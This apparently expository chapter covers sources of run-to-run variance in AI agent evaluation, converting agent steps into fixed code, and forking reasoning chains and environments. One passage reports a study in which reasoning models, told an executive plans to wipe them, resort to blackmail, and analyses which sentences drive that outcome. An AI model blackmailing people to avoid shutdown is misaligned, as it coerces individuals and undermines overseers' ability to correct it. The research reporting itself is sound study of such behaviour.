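The clock is easy to overlook when freezing tools, as it is when recording a run. If the policy accepts claims for 30 days and the lookup tool reads the real clock, the dinner claim will succeed one week and fail in a later week, even if the database hasn't changed.

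Live websites can differ even between two runs at the same moment. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists A/B tests, personalization, rate limits and anti-bot measures as causes. Using a saved copy of the pages removes this variation, but also the obstacles that a deployed agent would face.

For coding agents, the tool that varies may be a flaky test, one that can pass or fail on the same code. An engineer can find such tests by running the test suite several times on an agent's finished code. This holds the model's outputs fixed while the tool runs again each time.

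An overloaded service can cause failures that look like the agent's own. In *Before They Can Solve*, one model scored zero when requests exceeded the service's limit, but 0.347 on a clean rerun. The software had treated missing model responses as ordinary failed attempts.

Time limits cause a similar problem. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of the Terminal-Bench runs it analyzed because of infrastructure failures. It kept runs that reached the time limit and graded whatever state the agent had left. Of these, 11.8% passed. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so a slower server could lower their scores even if the models' outputs stayed the same.

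In its Terminal-Bench tests, Anthropic isolated one part of the environment by changing only the limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These experiments measured the environment's effect on the average score, not its share of the variance between runs.

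### Simulated users and model graders

Many agent benchmarks use one model to play the user and another to grade the result, and both add variation of their own.

Grading the same recorded runs several times isolates the variation that comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, repeated the full test three times for two models. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Grading the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. For Kimi, grading alone appears to vary more than the full test, even though the full test includes grading. Standard deviations from three repeats are too imprecise to show how much of the variance comes from the grader, but its contribution was clearly not negligible.

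Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment for *EVA-Bench*, a benchmark of voice agents for customer and employee services. They tested four systems on 213 scenarios, with five conversations per scenario, and had a model grade each conversation three times. On the model-graded measures, variation between conversations on the same scenario made up 40 to 80% of the total variance, and variation in grading made up 5.5 to 37.5%. Differences between scenarios made up the rest.

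Excluding variance between scenarios, grading accounted for 7 to 47% of the rest, depending on the system and the measure. Its share was largest for conciseness, which is partly a matter of taste, and smallest for whether the system had correctly transcribed details such as names and codes. Grading added no variation to task completion, because a program compares the final database with the correct one, but differences between conversations still accounted for 53 to 67% of the total variance in that measure.

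The tools in this experiment were deterministic, so those differences came from the agent, the simulated user and the speech systems. Bogavelli and colleagues did not separate the effects of these three sources. They checked each conversation for mistakes by the simulated user and replaced the 12% that failed the check, which keeps those mistakes from counting against the agent. But if a confusing agent provokes more of these mistakes, replacing the conversations may also remove some of its hardest cases.

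The grader mattered less in *AgentLens* (2026), which tested one coding agent five times. It attributes 60.5% of the variance in the overall score to formal verification of the agent's work, not to the judges' scores. On 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, the agent passed verification in some runs and failed in others.

Replacing the grader can change a score far more than rerunning the same one. On the same *MM-ToolSandBox* runs, Claude 4.5 Opus had a success rate of 48.8% when graded by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 53.5% when graded by Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% when graded by a Qwen model. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured how much of the variance in a chatbot benchmark's score came from the questions, the generated answers and the judges. In its default setup, consistent differences between judges accounted for more than 94%. Engineers should therefore use the same grader version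 for every run they compare.

Researchers measure the effect of a simulated user by keeping the agent fixed and changing the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) did this on *τ-bench* with GPT-4o as the agent, and found that the results varied with the model that played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user with people while keeping the agent and scoring the same.

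A recorded list of user messages has the same weakness as a recorded list of tool results. If the agent asks how many people attended the dinner and the next recorded message gives the date, the conversation no longer makes sense. The simulated user in *VitaBench* (2025) replies "I don't know" when its instructions don't contain the answer. This keeps it from inventing facts, although a real employee would usually know how many people attended.

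## Replacing model steps with fixed code

An engineer can permanently remove a step's variation by replacing the model with ordinary code, whereas freezing the step removes it only during an experiment. The usual method is to let an agent do the task several times, find the steps that never need judgment, write those steps as code, keep the model for the others, and test the resulting program on new cases.

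In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes replacing an agent with a Python script. Engineers at his company used a Slack channel to post links to code changes that needed review. The agent read the last ten messages, looked up each linked change on GitHub and tagged the messages whose changes were already merged or closed. Sometimes it also tagged changes that were still waiting for review, and nobody then reviewed them. The script has the same tools as the agent and can still call a model where an engineer wants one. The job needed no judgment, because GitHub already records whether a change is merged.

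In *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, Larson describes another job in which he replaced part of the model's work with code. An agent was supposed to pass on only critical security alerts, but it also let through less severe ones, however he worded the prompt. A script now filters the alerts by severity, and an agent works out who is responsible for the affected code. Larson says this works every time, but gives no counts.

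### Which steps can become code

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, sort steps by the results they can produce. An EXECUTE step calls a tool or computes a value, and needs no model. A DECIDE step chooses from a list of options, so the program can reject any other answer. A GENERATE step produces text or another value that the program can't list in advance. The expense claim contains all three:

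| Step | Type | After conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the receipt | DECIDE for the kind of meal, GENERATE for the amount and number of people | The model stays, because receipts and handwritten notes have no fixed form |
| 2. Look up the policy | EXECUTE | No change |
| 3. Decide what to pay | EXECUTE | Code pays the claim or the limit for the whole party, whichever is lower |
| 4. Post the payment | EXECUTE | No change |
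| 5. Write the notice | EXECUTE | Code fills in a standard letter |

This cuts the model calls from three to one. But the success rate rises only from 76% to 80%, because the model still misreads the receipt in one run out of five. Step 3 would also need a model if the policy allowed "reasonable" exceptions.

### From recorded runs to a program

A recorded run mixes necessary steps with retries and dead ends. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) separates them by comparing several runs of the same task. The compiler requires a call to follow an earlier one only if it uses a value that could have come only from that earlier call. When an agent repeats a call with slightly different inputs until it works, the compiler keeps only the last attempt, but it keeps every call when the inputs differ systematically, such as one search per song.

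The compiler then traces each input to its source: a constant, the user's request, an earlier result, a calculation or a judgment by the model. Only judgments need a model at run time. For a recurring payment request in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, this reduced the number of calls from 34 to 11. The program passed 15 of 21 tests on held-out cases. It failed when a case needed a branch that the recorded runs had never taken, and handed the case over instead of guessing.

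One recorded run is often too few for a model to write a program that works on new cases. García-Carrasco and colleagues had a model write programs from recorded runs of three kinds of AppWorld task, then tested each program on ten new cases. With one recording, the program for changing alarms solved four cases and the one for removing songs solved two. With three recordings, both solved all ten. A single recording contains only one cutoff year for the songs, for example, so the model can't tell from it that the year can change.

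With all the recordings, the programs solved 30 of 30 new cases, and the original agent solved 29. The median run cost $0.000023 instead of $0.002276 and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Each program recovered its cost after 31 to 50 runs, counting the recordings and the model's work in writing the program. The new cases used new data, but every instruction had already appeared in the recordings, so the test provides little evidence of how the programs would handle unfamiliar requests.

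*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency by running 120 data-analysis tasks three times each. It compared a plain agent, an agent with written instructions based on an earlier run, and a program that calls a model only at fixed points.

| | Agent | Agent with instructions | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Same tool calls as the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
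| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Time per run | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs and the instructions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the tasks, so part of the program's lead over the plain agent may come from the stronger model's work. Programs written only from a recorded run failed on some unseen cases, while those written from the general form of the request solved them all. Adding a recording to the general form mainly reduced the number of model calls.

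### Writing the code once, inside tested templates

In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes part of a program but does not decide the order in which the program's steps run. An engineer describes the workflow in a structured file. The system selects tested templates that handle tasks such as database access and retries, and the model writes only the business rules, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The program must then pass a security scan, a syntax and type check, a trial run in a sandbox and a comparison with known correct answers. If it fails, the model uses the error messages to rewrite the code.

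Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which involve turning a request into the right function call. The system produced correct programs for 384 of them, and its checks caught the other 16 before deployment. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while each request to a model took 552, so the code used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests. The paper reports 100% reliability for the deployed programs, but a wrong rule could still pass if it gave the right answer in every test.

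The paper's other test, on 5,680 invoices, is closer to reading a receipt. Code that searched for text patterns correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the date and total. A program that called a model to extract the fields got 80.0% right, the same as the model alone. (The paper gives the gap between 20.3% and 80.0% as 80 percentage points, but it is about 60.) The program's median time was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, but retries on a tenth of the invoices raised its mean to 10.3 seconds. These results support leaving step 1 of the expense claim to the model, although it got one key field in five wrong.

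The paper's health-insurance example divides the work in the same way. A model extracts four facts from a patient's notes, and code decides whether the insurer will cover a drug. If the blood-sugar value is implausible, the case goes to a person. Such checks can't catch a wrong value that looks plausible. For example, the misread dinner receipt would pass because "staff meal" is a valid kind of meal.

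### Code that calls the model at set points

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) start from a procedure that experts already follow. An engineer writes it as a program, often from a model's draft, and the program calls a model only for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. Rules in code are stricter than rules in a prompt. For example, if the program removes from the list every restaurant already in the itinerary, the model can't choose one twice.

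Qiu and colleagues tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips within a budget and other limits. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, 35.56% of their plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, and 10.40% for a standard agent loop. However, their plans violated users' stated requirements, such as the budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. The team had concentrated on coding the unstated commonsense rules.

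The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but also that 46% of the plans broke at least one such rule. The 35.56% figure is possible for the benchmark's 180-task validation set (64 of 180) but not for 1,000 tasks, so the systems may not have attempted the same tasks.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the advantage came just from knowing the rules. They added the same rules to the other agents' prompts and ran 100 tasks. Their system scored 37.2, and the best of the others, ATLAS, scored 24.5. This suggests that enforcing the rules in code helps, but the paper's definition of the score doesn't fit its main results. Applied to those results, the definition would give the two systems about 71 and 64.

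Two production systems give more practical evidence. One diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Copying a server's memory briefly freezes the server, so the program copies the memory only after the server has stopped receiving traffic. After this check was added, the number of copies that froze servers in use fell from about six a quarter to zero. The other system reports crashes in an Android app. It stops if it can't match a crash to a line of source code, instead of letting the model guess the cause, and it drafts a report only if it has found a code change that may have caused the crash. False reports fell from about 30% to 8%. These are rounded figures from daily operation, not controlled experiments.

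The programs are short, with 332 lines for the one that handles memory failures and 87 for another that handles leave requests. But the approach only works for tasks whose procedure can be written down. In simulated science experiments on growing plants and genetics, both this system and an ordinary agent failed, because the tasks required discoveries that no one could write into a fixed procedure in advance.

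### Turning recorded runs into guidance

AgentRR, the system in *Get Experience from Practice* (not the debugger agentrr), stores what it learns from recorded runs at more than one level of detail. The low-level version is a script with parameters for values that change, such as a name or date. The high-level version is a plan in words, which a model turns into actions. AgentRR uses the script when the application and screen layout match the recording, and the plan when they have changed.

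Check functions limit what AgentRR can do during replay. They can test whether the steps are in an allowed order, the required fields are complete, a value matches the user's request and a loop has run the right number of times. A check can be code or a written description that a small model applies, and a person can review it before use.

The evidence for AgentRR is thin. The paper's only case study is a web form that OpenAI's computer-using agent failed to complete after about three minutes, and the paper doesn't report AgentRR's success rate on the same form. In the example, a check stops AgentRR from filling in the date after the gate because no recorded run used that order, even though the form allows it. A similar check on the expense agent could block a harmless change in the order of its lookups.

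### Mistakes that repeat

Code gives the same result every time for the same input, so rerunning one case no longer shows how often the program fails. Suppose all the recorded expense claims were in euros, and the new code treats a $92 receipt as €92. If 5% of claims are in dollars, the code gets that 5% wrong. A model that makes random mistakes on 5% of claims has the same error rate, but the code's errors always affect the employees who travel to the United States. The engineer has to test many different claims to find such an error, but a single correction then fixes it for every later claim.

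A recorded run can pass on a mistake even if its answer was right. One task in *FlashScript* asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but the recorded run compared totals, which happened to give the same answer. The written instructions kept this shortcut, and the agent that followed them was right 67% of the time on that task, compared with 87% for the plain agent. Sabouri and colleagues' program avoided the mistake because the model that wrote it had to plan first, and corrected the shortcut in the plan.

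Mistakes can also enter when a model turns a specification into code. In the health-insurance example in *Compiled AI*, the specification requires a body mass index between 10 and 100, but the program printed in the paper checks only blood sugar. Unless another part of the program checks the index, a misplaced decimal point that turns 27.5 into 275 could cause a patient's drug to be wrongly approved, and would do so every time.

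Tests written by the same model may not catch such errors. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the model copied the data from its recordings, ran its program on the copy and reported that the program worked. The researchers now require programs to read from the real system.

A model also writes the program, so the program can vary between runs. When García-Carrasco and colleagues had the model write each of their three programs three times, the nine versions had between 13 and 20 steps. All nine solved their ten test cases, but some used a model call where others used code. An engineer should therefore keep the tested version and test any new one from the beginning.

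### Handing control back to the model

Programs that operate websites and apps can fail when the screen changes. *AutoRPA* (2026) makes recorded actions less fragile by using a button's attributes to identify it instead of its position. This helps if the button moves, but not if the site adds a confirmation page. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) warns that scripts can fail without an error, so a test has to check for the expected result, not just that the script finished.

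*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's completed run into a program made of expected screens and the actions that lead from one to the next. On replay, the program checks the screen before each action. To add a contact, for example, it confirms that the form is open before typing the name. If the screen doesn't match, the agent takes over from that point. On one web benchmark, successful replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent and made no per-step model calls.

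A program could pass its screen checks without completing the task. One filled in the whole contact form and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared. PreAct therefore runs each new program again from a clean start and keeps it only if the benchmark's scorer confirms the result. To measure the effect of this test, Li had the system attempt the same tasks twice, first with no stored programs and then with those kept from the first pass.

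| Benchmark | Tasks | Change on the second pass, with the test | Without the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 tasks | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (website) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

On the website, many programs read values from pages that later changed, and the test rejected about 83% of them. That left PreAct with no program for most tasks, and this version had no agent to fall back on. When Li let the agent handle tasks without a program, the loss shrank to 1.0 task, which could easily be chance. The test also repeats every action, so running it on the expense claim would require a test ledger.

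Other systems hand control to a model in different ways. El Yadouni and Li's design sends any request that doesn't closely match a stored program to a general agent. If it misses a valid match, the agent runs as usual, but a false match could carry out the wrong procedure, and they haven't measured how often that happens. They also don't compile a task if the recordings leave an irreversible action unclear. Sabouri and colleagues call the model for a single value. Their example program looks up "LA" in a list of known cities and calls the model only if the list has no match. Programs in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) can use a model for the check itself, to judge whether the screen fits a description. This is more flexible than a fixed rule but may give different answers in different runs.

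When fixed code hands a case to the model, the result can again vary between runs. Suppose the expense program handles 90% of claims correctly and sends the other 10% to the original agent, which succeeds 76% of the time. The overall success rate is 97.6%, but results for the claims sent to the agent still vary between runs as much as before. If a new receipt format then makes every claim fail the program's check, all claims go to the agent and the overall success rate drops to 76%, even though the code and the model are unchanged. The engineer should log which claims go to the agent, watch for a rise in their number and measure the agent's success rate separately.

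The agent also needs a record of what the program has already done. If the program stops after posting the payment and the agent restarts the claim, the employee could receive €92 twice. If the program passes on the payment reference, the agent can check the ledger before restarting the claim.

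## Forking a chain of reasoning to find where the outcome is decided

Step 1 of the expense workflow still needs a model after the engineer has turned the other steps into code. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences, called a chain of thought, before it reports what the receipt shows. If the run fails, an engineer can't tell from the log which of them led to the wrong reading, but can fork the run partway through the chain of thought and check how often new continuations succeed.

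### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix is the V(t) of the five-step claim, measured after each sentence instead of each step. Engineers estimate it as the share of fresh continuations that succeed:

1. Record a run and split its reasoning into sentences.
2. For each t, keep the prompt and the first t sentences, and sample 100 continuations through to the final answer, using the original settings.
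3. Score the answers and record the share that are correct as V(t).
4. Plot V(t) against t and look for changes larger than the sampling error.

Suppose the note on a dinner receipt is smudged, and the model ends up reporting a staff meal. Forking the run gives these values:

| Text kept | Correct continuations out of 100 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt only | 60 | 0.60 |
| + "The bill is for two dinners at €46 each." | 62 | 0.62 |
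| + "The writing at the bottom is probably the waiter's name." | 15 | 0.15 |

With 100 continuations, a value near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between two such values has a standard error of about 0.07, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.62 could easily be chance. The drop to 0.15 is nearly eight times its own standard error.

In a long chain, some changes will look significant by chance. Among 100 pairs of neighboring values, about five would differ significantly at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. Counting only changes of more than about 0.25 makes even one false alarm unlikely. Very small samples are much less reliable. With four continuations, a prefix with a true success rate of 0.5 will produce at least three successes 31% of the time.

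The value before a sentence is the probability-weighted average of the values after each sentence the model could write next. If 30% of the time the model guesses that the note is a waiter's name, and those continuations average 0.15, the other 70% must average 0.82 to give 0.62. The engineer can check this without new samples by grouping the 100 continuations from the second row by their first sentence.

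This averaging also limits how often large changes can occur. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRIAR* that the squared changes in value over a run add up, on average, to V(0)(1 − V(0)). For the smudged receipt this is 0.24, and the drop from 0.62 to 0.15 alone contributes 0.22, so changes that large can happen only about once per run on average. Their training method forks mostly from prefixes whose outcome is still undecided. Uncertainty about the next token is a poor way to find these prefixes, because the wording of one more check can be uncertain long after the answer is settled.

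The length limit on continuations can distort the success rates measured at each fork. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, forked the reasoning of two small models on 89 math problems and gave every continuation 1,024 reasoning tokens, regardless of prefix length. A later fork therefore has more tokens in total, so its success rate can jump just because the remaining work fits within the limit. On problems that one of the models, Ministral-3, couldn't solve almost immediately, the share it solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192.

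Bulut therefore compared each prefix with new attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met the criteria for a prefix with an advantage that new attempts couldn't match. One in 178 understates how common such prefixes are, because a breakthrough partway through was possible in only 51 combinations. Of the rest, 84 were never solved and 43 were solved almost from the start. An engineer can keep the total number of tokens equal by giving each fork only the tokens that the original run had left.

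### Forking at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced this kind of analysis at the level of single tokens. At each position in one GPT-3.5 answer, they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by the tokens' probabilities. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the mix of answers.

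In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. During the first part of its response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and from then on almost every continuation gave her name as the final answer. The model began with only about 40% confidence in any one answer, but a check at the end of the run would have shown near certainty.

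Sudden changes appeared in 63% of the answers when the model had to join the last letters of several names, in 43% on a broad knowledge test, and in none when it had to track a coin. These shares are rough because each task had 30 questions. Some changes came at unlikely places. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail that the solution didn't need.

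The study's formula also weights each continuation by its probability. Sampling already makes likely continuations more common, so this counts their probability twice and can let a few of them dominate the result. A plain average of the sampled continuations is safer.

The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. Forking by sentence reduces the number of positions but is still expensive. A chain of 100 sentences with 100 continuations from each requires 10,000 continuations. These average half the length of a full run, so together they cost about as much as 5,000 full runs.

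*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways to reduce this computation. The team collected 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each token they tried. Most of the fluctuation in small samples disappeared, leaving long, smooth stretches separated by a few sharp changes. The error fell with the square root of the number of continuations, as it does for independent samples.

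The method first finds the sharp changes, then smooths the stretches between them by averaging neighboring positions. With forks at every fourth token, smoothing made five continuations per position as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 as accurate as about 100. At 100 continuations, smoothing no longer helped.

Smoothing works worst around sharp changes, which matter most to someone diagnosing a failure. It had no advantage over the raw data around changes of 0.15 and was slightly less accurate around changes of 0.20 or more. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64% of the time. Placing forks far apart also blurs sharp changes. With 30 continuations, the error near them rose from 0.07 with forks every four tokens to 0.16 with forks every 16.

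An engineer could therefore fork at widely spaced points first, then sample at every sentence between neighboring points whose values differ, without smoothing the results. This would miss a drop that the model recovers from before the next point, but such a drop can't explain the run's failure.

### Measuring what one sentence contributes

A drop in value shows that a sentence matters in its context, but deleting the sentence may not remove its idea. If the engineer cuts the sentence about the waiter, the model may still write two sentences later that the note must be the server's name. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) develops measures that account for this.

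The researchers used a test scenario in which a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe the model that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

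Their basic measure, importance, compares the results when the model keeps a sentence with the results when it writes something different in its place. They ignore continuations that begin with a similar sentence, because these would hide the effect. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a)), where p(a) is the probability of result a with the sentence and p′(a) is its probability without it. The divergence is zero when the sentence makes no difference. For the sentence about the waiter, the success rate is 0.15 with the sentence and 0.82 without it, which gives a divergence of 1.1.

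Resilience measures how persistently a sentence's idea returns after the sentence is removed. The procedure cuts the text just before the sentence, samples a new continuation and finds the sentence in it closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, it cuts again before the new sentence and repeats. The score is the number of rounds in which the idea returns. A stricter version of importance, called importance++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

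Basic importance was similar for every kind of sentence. With the stricter measure, importance++, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a result with a probability of 60%, that is a shift of two to four percentage points. The survival statements also disappeared after one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence.

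Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements do little to cause the blackmail, though they don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part. A model could act on an aim it doesn't write down. All the runs ended in blackmail, so the results don't show what leads a model to decide against it.

Sometimes no single sentence decides the outcome. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations from the end of each sentence, keeping the reasoning up to that point. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they kept more of the reasoning. An engineer who looked only for a sudden change would find nothing wrong with such a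 run.

### Text the model writes and text someone inserts

Typing a sentence into the reasoning, such as "Wait, the note might name a client", is a simpler way to test an idea's effect, but Macar and colleagues found that it can badly underestimate that effect. They tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or a pause. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. The added sentences changed the blackmail rate very little.

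They also sampled new sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects than the inserted sentences, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate reactions differed less than the final results. The model's reasoning continued unaffected after 11% of its own sentences and 25 to 28% of the inserted ones, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 67% of its own sentences and 62 to 65% of the inserted ones.

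A model's next token depends only on the text so far, so a pasted sentence has the same effect as an identical one that the model wrote. The difference between pasted and sampled sentences must therefore come from their wording and how well they fit the context. A sampled sentence tends to refer to the plan in the preceding text, while a generic "But I'm not sure" is easy to ignore. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit.

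*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models' uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is three to four times lower when they continue their own text than on other text. Surprising input raises this uncertainty. This explains why an insertion can disturb a model, but not why it changes the final decision less.

The models don't need to detect the edit explicitly. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that had been warned that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting changes, and no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

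Models also recover well from inserted mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, added false facts, wrong steps and random characters to the reasoning of nine open-weight models, then sampled eight continuations from each altered text. Most continuations still reached the right answer, but early insertions did more harm, and recovering could more than triple the length of the reasoning. The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the values were high before the insertions. Recovery may be less common when the original value is 0.60.

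For the smudged receipt, the engineer should therefore sample sentences until the model generates one on its own suggesting that the note names a client, then measure the value from there. If only 2% of the sampled sentences suggest this, collecting 100 of them takes about 5,000 attempts, though each attempt needs only one sentence.

### Whether late forks lower accuracy

One experiment appears to show that forking late hurts performance. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) took answers from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and sampled new continuations from the 25th and the 200th token. Performance on a multiple-choice test dropped substantially at both points, and more at the later one. They conclude that the model commits to a path as it writes, and that departing from it late is more likely to fail.

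This doesn't fit the averaging rule. If the prefixes come from ordinary runs and the settings stay the same, stopping a run at token 200 and resampling the rest is equivalent to sampling a complete new run, so the average accuracy should be the same wherever the fork is. As a run commits to a path, its chance of success moves closer to 0 or 1, but the average across prefixes doesn't change. If a model succeeds 60% of the time and the outcome is nearly settled by token 200, then 60% of the prefixes will almost always lead to success and 40% almost never will.

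The drop must therefore have another cause. The forks may have had different sampling settings or a tighter length limit, or the prefixes may not have been a fair sample of the model's runs. Scoring by majority vote would also produce a drop, because complete new runs can outvote a run that starts with a mistake, while forks of that run tend to repeat the mistake.

Choosing prefixes only from successful runs would also lower the score, because some of those runs were lucky, but the effect may be small. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) chose 379 points at which a small model would already have answered correctly if made to stop. New continuations from those points still ended with the correct answer 96.4% of the time.

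Bulut's results also show no sign that late forks do harm. In each of nine comparisons with equal total tokens, continuing from the model's own prefix beat starting again. However, Bulut selected these prefixes for their high success rate, so they don't represent late prefixes in general.

Someone who wants a variety of answers should fork early or start again, as Yang, Li and Holtzman advise. The advice holds even if their explanation is wrong, because a model has fewer plausible next tokens as it writes, which tends to make late forks resemble each other.

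### Why forks don't count as independent runs

Forks of the same prefix share that prefix's effect on the outcome. Suppose an engineer forks a task at a point where half of all runs have a prefix with a 0.9 probability of success and the other half have one with a 0.3 probability. The overall success rate is 0.60, and the variance of a single result is 0.24. Differences between prefixes account for 0.09 of that variance, and differences between continuations of the same prefix account for the other 0.15.

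The formula for several runs on each of several tasks applies here too, with prefixes in place of tasks. With J prefixes and K continuations from each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

0.09/J + 0.15/(JK).

Ten prefixes with ten continuations each give a variance of 0.009 + 0.0015 = 0.0105, a standard error of 0.10. A hundred full runs give a variance of 0.24/100 = 0.0024, a standard error of 0.05. The 100 forks therefore estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 23 full runs (0.24/0.0105). A hundred forks of a single prefix estimate it less precisely than three full runs, and adding more forks hardly helps, because they only measure that prefix's success rate more precisely.

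Forking saves the compute needed to generate the prefix again, but often not enough to make up for this. If the forks start halfway through, the ten prefixes and 100 continuations take as much compute as 55 full runs, which would have a standard error of 0.07.

The engineer should calculate the error of an overall success rate estimated from forks using the spread of the prefixes' averages, because pooling all 100 forks would make the interval much too narrow. But the 100 continuations of a single prefix are independent samples for estimating that prefix's value, so the standard error of 0.05 at a success rate near 0.60 is correct there.

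The same distinction matters when researchers generalize about reasoning. Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment generated a huge number of continuations, but its conclusions about each model rest on 20 original runs. To study how a model screens job applicants, they did the opposite, collecting 500 original runs for each version of a résumé and sampling only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect. This design is much better for learning what usually sways the model than for explaining any single run.

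### Where users can continue partial reasoning

Forking inside a chain of thought requires a service that accepts unfinished reasoning and continues it. Napa and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the services for proprietary frontier models didn't allow this. They did it with four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can do the same, because the software continues the text it receives.

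OpenAI's older completion models also continued any text they were given, so Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues could fork GPT-3.5 at every token. Claude Fable 5.2 lets users send back complete blocks of reasoning, but they can't fork in the middle of a block this way. Users of such models have to fork between complete messages or tool calls, and if the agent has already changed any files or databases, they must also restore those.

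## Forking an agent's run together with its environment

The simplest way to fork a run is to edit an earlier message in a chat. ChatGPT and Claude keep the conversation up to that message, generate a new reply, and let the user switch back to the old branch. Copying the text is enough, because the model's reply depends only on the text before it. An agent's next step also depends on the files, databases and programs that its earlier tool calls changed, so forking its run requires restoring those too.

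### What a fork has to restore

If an engineer forks the €80 expense run just before the payment step but copies only the conversation, the ledger will already contain a payment that isn't in the conversation, and the fork may pay the employee again.

A coding agent changes files and also leaves programs running, and a fork has to restore both to the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program holding contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the program's memory leaves it working on files that have changed since that memory was saved. Some coding agents reset their files with Git, a version-control tool, which leaves the running programs as they were.

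If a fork runs a week after the original, a login may have expired or a permission may have been revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime whose checkpoints save the agent's messages and pending actions, but not the state of outside services. When the runtime forks a checkpoint, it discards the pending actions and removes any permissions that have expired or been revoked. This is safer than an exact copy, but the fork may then fail only because it lacks a permission that the original run had.

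### Actions that no one can undo

Restoring a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works, does not undo the agent's actions outside it. It cannot unsend an email, and refunding a payment leaves two transactions on the employee's account. Dong and colleagues note that undoing changes to a remote database requires help from the service, which could, for example, hold changes back until the run is complete.

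Forking against live services can also repeat an action. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an agent writes slightly different requests after a restore, so a service treats them as new and may repeat a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

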